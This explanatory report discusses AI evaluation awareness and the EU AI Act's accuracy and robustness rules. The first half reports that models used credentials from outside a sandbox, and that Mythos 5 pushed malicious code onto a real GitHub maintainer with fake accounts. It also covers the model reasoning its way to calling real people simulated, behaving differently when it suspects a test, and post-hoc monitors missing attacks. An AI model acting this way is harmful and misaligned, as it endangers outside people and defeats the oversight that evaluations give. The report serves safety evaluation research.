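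Whether a model suspects a test does not matter if it behaves the same way in either case. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things that it would not do to real people, much as people do in video games.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

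Anthropic tested its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). But in UK AISI's own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend and respects the limits they set (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

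Suspicion of being tested could explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios, and broke the rules at Mythos 5's rate of 39% in the other 4%, those 4% would add about 1.6 points to its score (0.04 × 39%). Breaking the rules in 1.6% of the scenarios where it suspected a test would add about 1.5 points more, bringing the score to 3.1%.

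Using a different figure gives a much more reassuring result. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test appeared to affect something the model did, cheema reports, citing the system card Anthropic published for the model. If the same was true in the sandbox, and all the violations happened in the other 57% of scenarios, the violation rate in those scenarios would be 5.4% (3.1% ÷ 0.57). That is still far below 39%, so most of the improvement would be real. Neither the 96% nor the 43% comes from the sandbox test, so it is unclear which calculation is closer to the truth.

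### Why Anthropic rated the risk as low

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledged that the model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested makes it harder to predict how it will behave in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the assessment as a "delta", a statement of what has changed, so the assessment appears to build on an earlier argument by Anthropic.

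Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes that argument for Mythos 5. It says the model is unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and the expected harm from its known faults is low. Anthropic also thinks it very unlikely that it has missed a severe fault that affects the model's behaviour in all situations. A fault that appears only in some situations is harder to rule out, but Anthropic expects little harm from it, partly because monitoring and restricted access would probably prevent a catastrophe.

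The claim that Anthropic has not missed a severe fault is based on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how it trained these models, and on its tests of their behaviour. Evaluation awareness most directly weakens the evidence from tests. The report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The safeguards are a separate reason for the low rating because they are supposed to work even if the model misbehaves, so the rating could be right even if the 3.1% figure is misleading.

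Outside checks on the August argument were limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic's tests had also missed problems before. In September it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Those tests had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, and Anthropic does not blame evaluation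 awareness. A test can therefore miss a fault even when the model does not recognise it as a test, because the testers never created the situation that triggers the fault.

### The incident in July

AISI's own incident happened in July 2026, during an exercise in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. To learn what an attacker could do with the models, the institute gave them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

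In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a software project on GitHub whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model continued after another developer warned that the code was malicious, and stopped only when the run reached its length limit. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

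The obvious explanation is that the model took the maintainer for part of the exercise, and its written reasoning partly supports this. At one point the model concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it still treated the developers as part of the scenario. If this explanation is right, telling the model that the people are real would be a simple remedy.

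### The replays in October

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During a long task, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, while another program invented the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

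With about four of the added statements, when researchers asked Mythos 5 separately about an attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. By the rule of three, its true chance of stopping was probably no more than about 12%.

When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. The explicit ban had a large effect, while information about who would be harmed had no detectable effect. Three attacks in 25 runs despite a ban is still a lot, and the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

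If the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real, evidence that the maintainer was real should have made attacks less common. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model concluded that nothing was real partly because this let it continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though many real programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

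An important objection to the replays is that they really were simulations. A model that noticed this could have had good reason to disregard the added statements, and its answers to direct questions do not prove what it had concluded while working. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it recognised simulations so often. Mythos 5 recognised them much less often, but it may have had suspicions that did not appear in its written reasoning.

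Anthropic got a slightly different result when it replayed the incident with the malicious package. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It did stop when the evidence was unambiguous. Whether a model believes its surroundings are real can therefore affect what it does, but other factors matter too.

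### Whether newer models behave better

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, several times each, and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
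| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had attack rates of zero, but they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were mostly harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. An attack in those runs still broke the rules of the exercise, but the model might act differently on the real internet.

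Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 clearly did better on this test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic partly credits better training, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test. Anthropic's view has some experimental support, since adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But AISI found that the newer models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation, so both explanations could be partly right.

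The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, the newer models attempted a delivery in at most 1% of runs. These figures do not contradict each other, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, but AISI's figures alone are far more reassuring.

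### Mentioning a test, believing in it and acting on it

A model can mention testing without concluding that it is in a test, recognise a test without mentioning it, or recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. A figure for "awareness" can refer to any of these.

The easiest sign to count is how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the share of runs in which the model recognised the test while working could be well below 45%. A model that mentions tests less often does not necessarily recognise fewer of them. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found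 that one model brought up the possibility less than another, although both could tell tests from real use.

The 96% for Mythos 5.2 covers cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is weaker than concluding that it was. A cautious model might also consider this during ordinary work, so the figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which Mythos 5.2 does so in real use.

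A model's beliefs are much harder to measure. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Its researchers have since examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements expressed more confidence than its internal state did, or were inconsistent with that state.

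The 43% figure is meant to measure how often awareness of a test affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test seems connected to a concrete choice. That choice might be to leave a password alone, or only to add a remark about the test to an otherwise identical answer. The shares for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were 32%, 35% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

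### Real use and more realistic tests

Testers can measure the effect by running the same scenario in a plain version and a more realistic one. Suppose, as in two rows of the first table, that a model suspects a test in 90% of the plain cases and misbehaves in 1.9%, while in the realistic version it suspects a test in 50% of cases and misbehaves in 5.5%. From these figures, testers can calculate that the model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. The 10% is an estimate of how it would behave if it suspected nothing, obtained without building a perfectly convincing test. The calculation assumes that the two versions differ only in how suspicious they look, and that testers can detect suspicion the model does not mention.

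More realistic tests can be more dangerous. UK AISI allowed internet access in July because a real attacker would have it, which let the test reach real people. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were clearly necessary, but restricted access may make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested.

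Records of real use are not staged, but models sometimes treat real work as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's output describes the situation as unreal, because its output may one day describe real people the same way.

Records are useful only if somebody finds the misbehaviour in them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents, but the search left out some tests that had also had internet access. After finding a fourth incident among those, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. It found no further cases as serious. But Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor,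 which reviews transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, so a search that finds nothing may have missed similar cases. Testers can check how well a search recognises such cases by including known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

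## The EU AI Act: requiring accuracy and robustness when evidence is incomplete

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to show that certain AI systems are accurate and robust before selling them, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. Lawmakers left much of the detail to technical standards, most of which are unfinished. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

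### What Article 15 requires

The requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the rule on accuracy and robustness. Four of its provisions concern evidence:

- Companies must design the system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life.
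- They must declare its levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems.
- The Commission, the EU's executive, must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission uses "accuracy" to mean a system's ability to perform its task, which is broader than the share of right answers. The seller of a recruitment tool could therefore report the share of suitable applicants that the tool finds, but would have to justify that choice of measure in the technical documentation.

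How much evidence a provider (the company that develops and sells an AI system) needs depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider says it is for. Advertisements and sales talk help define that purpose, as does the manual, according to the text of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider that advertises a recruitment tool for every kind of job needs evidence for all of them, much more than if it offered the tool only for sorting German-language applications for warehouse work. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties.

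For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, providers check for themselves that a system complies, including that it is accurate enough, before they sell it. Many medical devices need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation officially authorised to do such checks. National authorities can inspect a system after it goes on sale and impose fines of up to €15 million, or more for very large companies.

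### Unfinished standards and later dates

Companies can look to harmonised standards to learn what an "appropriate level" is. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the European Commission's request. Their subjects include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirement. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but must then build the argument themselves.

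The table combines information from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, the Institute for Standardization of Serbia and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

| Subject of the standard | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Comment period on the draft closed on 6 January 2026 |
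| Risk management | Consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Consultation until 30 July 2026, publication expected in January 2027 |
| Bias, and data quality | Consultation expected in September 2026 |

A trade union body that attended a drafting meeting in November 2025 called the standards "long-overdue" in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. In October, CEN and CENELEC had decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its consultation went well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Skipping the vote saves time, but companies could end up following a standard with faults that experts had pointed out.

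The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay some of its rules. The main reasons lawmakers gave included the late standards and countries' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

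The Commission had proposed to start the rules some months after the standards were ready, and no later than these dates. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that telecoms companies wanted the rules to start a full year after the standards were in place, while the consumer organisation BEUC and several campaign groups objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which might have weighed these savings against any harm from systems left unchecked for another 16 months.

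Companies have a reasonable case for waiting for the standards, because tests they pay for now may turn out to be useless once the standards are published. But the standards may not help much with the hardest question, which is what level of accuracy is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to explain how to choose, measure and document metrics, but to leave companies to decide what level is acceptable. In 2027, a company may therefore know how to write its report but still not know whether a score of 80% is enough.

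Many older systems will be exempt from the rules for longer. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Software companies change their products often, so many will lose this exemption quickly. But a recruitment tool with an unchanged design can become less accurate as the applicants change, and it would stay exempt.

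### The choices behind "accurate enough"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the minimum. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One app's makers claimed 99.8% accuracy, which means little because the disease is so rare.

Recruitment has the same problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 job applicants are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the 950 who are unsuitable, so it is 95% accurate. The table compares it with two invented tools that select some applicants for an interview.

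| | Rejects everyone | Strict tool | Generous tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected, out of 50 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected, out of 950 | 0 | 19 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.1% | 89.5% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | – | 51% | 30% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| F2 score | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The generous tool has the lowest accuracy, although it finds 40 of the 50 people the employer is looking for. The F scores combine the positive predictive value (P) and the sensitivity (S) in one number:

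Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × S ÷ (β² × P + S)

A higher β gives more weight to sensitivity. The strict tool scores slightly higher when β is 1, and the generous tool scores much higher when β is 2. A provider could therefore make either tool look better by choosing β, and few employers would notice. Reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value separately shows the trade-off.

Another way to balance the errors is to state how bad each one is. Suppose that rejecting a suitable applicant is U times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. The weighted total of errors is then 19 + 30U for the strict tool and 95 + 10U for the generous one, so the generous tool is better if U is more than 3.8. Comparing the tools by accuracy means setting U to 1, so that both errors count equally. An employer with plenty of good applicants might choose a low value because interviews cost money, while the applicants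 would probably choose a higher one. More data cannot settle this disagreement. In medicine, where one of the errors may be a death, some people object to setting any value for U.

An employer can observe job performance only for people it hired, so a test on past employees may not apply to the kinds of applicant it used to turn away, as Mukundan and colleagues point out. If some people applied more than once, the provider should also put all of each person's applications in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise the tool may do well on the test by recognising people from its training data.

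Even a large test can include too few people of a particular kind to measure accuracy precisely. The generous tool found 40 of 50 suitable applicants, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 67% to 89%. The documentation must also give accuracy for relevant groups of people. If ten suitable applicants were over 55 and the tool found eight, the interval for that group would run from 49% to 94%. A test can also include the right share of women and the right share of older people, but hardly any older women.

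The provider then has to decide whether a sensitivity of 80% is enough. It could compare the tool with human recruiters, but the average recruiter is a lower standard than the best one. The accuracy needed also depends on the tool's role, because a tool that decides whose application a recruiter reads first doesn't need to be as accurate as one that rejects applications no one has read. Police forces make a similar choice when they set a threshold for face recognition.

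Uncertainty makes the minimum harder to apply. If the required sensitivity were 75%, the generous tool would pass on its estimate of 80%, but it would fail if the whole confidence interval had to be above 75%. To meet the stricter requirement with the same estimate, the provider would need to test the tool on about 250 suitable applicants, which would mean about 5,000 applicants in all.

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate, so the generous tool's value would be 67% instead of 30% at an employer where 20% of applicants are suitable. If the instructions give sensitivity and specificity, employers can calculate the value for their own applicants. The calculation is accurate only if the tool distinguishes suitable from unsuitable applicants as well at their workplace as it did in testing. It may not be, since results for one sepsis model varied widely between hospitals.

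### Robustness of what, and to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness can't be tested until someone specifies what should stay stable and what might disturb it. An existing standard for neural networks describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do.

Tamponi and colleagues use the phrase "robustness of what" to refer to what should stay stable. Suppose 1,000 applicants resubmit their CVs in a different file format. The generous tool drops ten of the suitable people it had selected and picks ten other suitable people. It still finds 40 of the 50 suitable people, so its accuracy has not changed, but 20 people got a different result because of the file format. A provider would need to check individual decisions to find this serious fault, because checking only whether accuracy is stable would not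 reveal it.

What a system must be robust to depends on its use. A program that reads medical scans may have to cope with different scanners and patients of different sizes. A recruitment tool may have to cope with spelling mistakes, unusual job titles and gaps between jobs. Resistance to deliberate attack is essential for a driverless car, but may matter little to a researcher forecasting the spread of a virus. Article 15 covers attacks under cybersecurity, although computer scientists often count them under robustness too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats both concepts as resilience against disruptions to performance.

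Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one general standard can cover all this. They propose general standards for terms and principles, separate standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests that companies can add to. A standard for recruitment tools could, for example, require providers to test the tool on the same CV in several formats. This would clearly improve on "as resilient as possible", but it would still leave open how many changed decisions are too many.

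AI agents are harder to test in this way because they can take many different actions over a long period. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance. It gives the example of an agent that ran a vending machine for Anthropic. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A list of file formats and spelling mistakes would not have revealed this weakness, because much of the trouble came from people talking the agent into bad deals. Many agents also fall outside Article 15 because their uses do not count as high-risk.

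### What the provider and the employer would each have to show

A provider knows how it built and tested its recruitment tool, but the employer knows more about its own applicants and how its recruiters use the scores. Mukundan and colleagues propose combining this knowledge in a "validity case", a written argument that states each claim behind a decision, the evidence for it, the uses that the evidence permits and what happens if the claim is wrong.

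The provider would supply evidence of what the tool can do and where it fails. The employer, as the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), would have to justify using it for its own applicants and hiring process. An independent assessor would review the case if errors could cause severe harm or if the parties had strong reasons to present weak evidence as strong. The assessor could reach four conclusions, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

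| Finding | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | The tool measures "fit" with the company |
| The claim is clear but the evidence is too weak | Get better evidence, narrow the use or do without the tool | The provider tested the tool only on people whom employers had hired |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | The tool predicts who will stay in warehouse jobs, and recruiters still read every application |
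| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the use and review past decisions | People with low scores stay just as long as others |

Article 26 of the AI Act already requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. But the Article does not require an employer to test a tool on its own applicants before using it. The validity case would add this step.

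A validity case would also be expensive. An employer with 200 applicants a year may have only ten suitable ones, too few for a useful test of its own. It would have to share data with similar employers, or rely on the provider's evidence and keep a person in charge of every rejection. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that a completed form does not guarantee good decisions and that nobody has yet shown that validity cases improve them.

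Providers may also have trouble with their part, because many recruitment tools use a language model from another company. The provider is responsible for the tool's compliance but may be unable to find out what it needs to know about the model, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and access the provider will get. Even with little information, the provider can test the finished tool on real applications, but it will find it harder to establish whether the model was trained on them, and it will have to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

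### Proof before sale and monitoring afterwards

Testing a hiring system before sale can keep a bad one off the market, but the tests usually involve applicants other than those of the employer that will use it. Monitoring after sale covers that employer's own applicants, but some of them may be harmed before anyone notices a fault. Monitoring can also miss the most important errors, because the employer sees how the people it hired perform but not how those it rejected would have performed.

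The generous tool rejects 865 of the 1,000 applicants, including ten who are suitable. An employer could look for such mistakes by interviewing some rejected applicants at random. If it interviewed 100 and found none suitable, the true share of suitable people among those rejected could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, or 26 of the 865. The tool would then have found only about 61% of the suitable applicants, not 80%. Random interviews are still worth doing because they would soon expose a tool that rejected most of the suitable applicants.

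The AI Act requires providers to assess a high-risk system before sale and then to collect and review experience from its use. Deployers must report serious incidents, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. They must also keep its automatic records for at least six months. That is too short to check the predictions of a tool that predicts whether people will stay for a year, so the provider's instructions should ask deployers to keep the records longer where privacy law allows it.

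The original Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can now adapt their monitoring to their products, but authorities may find it harder to compare the results. The rules start to apply to providers of recruitment tools only three months after the guidance is due.

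In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to connect the two kinds of evidence for AI in medical devices. Under guidance from December 2024, updated in August 2025, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned in its first assessment does not count as a "substantial modification".

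Such plans suit software that improves often, because the manufacturer has to set the test before it knows the result. They are of little use when the device stays the same but the patients change. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure how well AI devices perform in real use and detect a decline. In January 2026 it announced that it would not enforce its device rules for certain programs that give a clinician a single recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate and the clinician can review the reasons for it. Evidence from hospitals matters more for these programs, because the FDA will not have reviewed any evidence before their release.

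### Acting on weak evidence

Regulators often have to decide before good evidence exists. The 2026 International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help to produce it. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who look for faults. A rule that fits the evidence is more likely to work and less likely to burden useful systems needlessly.

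Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can favour inaction. Some risks are hard to study, and companies may control the data that would reveal them. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. Casper and colleagues still want governments to consider evidence, and argue that the first aim of regulation should be to find and study the risks.

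The two papers therefore agree on much of what governments should do now. They leave a harder question about what to do while the evidence is still missing. One way to approach it is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose there is a probability p that a system is harmful. Allowing a harmful system costs H, and blocking a harmless one costs B in lost benefits. Blocking has the lower expected cost if:

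p > B ÷ (B + H)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the lost benefit, a 10% chance of harm is enough to justify blocking the system. If the harm and the lost benefit are equal, the chance of harm has to be more than 50%. So no single standard of proof is right for every system. The formula doesn't give values for the lost benefit (B) and the harm (H), which are often as uncertain as the chance of harm (p). People who disagree about a system will usually disagree about these values too.

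The harm from a mistake depends heavily on whether it can be reversed. An employer can switch off a faulty recruitment tool in a day, but it can rarely give the rejected applicants the jobs they would have had, and many of them will never find out that the tool was wrong. This supports acting early, as Casper and colleagues want. But blocking a good system can also do permanent harm. If regulators had kept AI out of Swedish breast screening until a trial had measured deaths, radiologists would probably have found some cancers later than they did. A temporary restriction with a review date needs less evidence than a permanent ban, because it does less harm if it turns out to be wrong. A duty to keep records also needs less evidence, because a government can drop it if the records prove useless.

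Who pays for the evidence also matters. A rejected applicant sees one decision, while the provider may have data on thousands and earns money from the tool. If regulators act only on proof of harm and nobody has to look for it, a provider that never tests its tool for unfair rejections is safer from regulation than one that does. Requiring providers to test removes this advantage. But a test with 5,000 applicants may cost a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, so this requirement can also protect the largest providers from competition. Small businesses told the Commission that they wanted support tools and guidance more than changes to the law, according to Niestadt. A public test set for recruitment tools would spread the cost, and Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage such benchmarks.

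By these two criteria, the EU had better reasons to delay some requirements than others. A provider that has to prove a level of robustness without a standard may pay for the wrong tests. Declaring a tool's sensitivity, and how many people were in the test that measured it, is much cheaper, and a mistaken declaration is easy to correct. Without standards, employers would have found these declarations hard to compare, and some countries might have had no authority to check them. But an employer choosing a recruitment tool in 2026 would have known whether its advertised 95% accuracy was any better than the result of rejecting every applicant.
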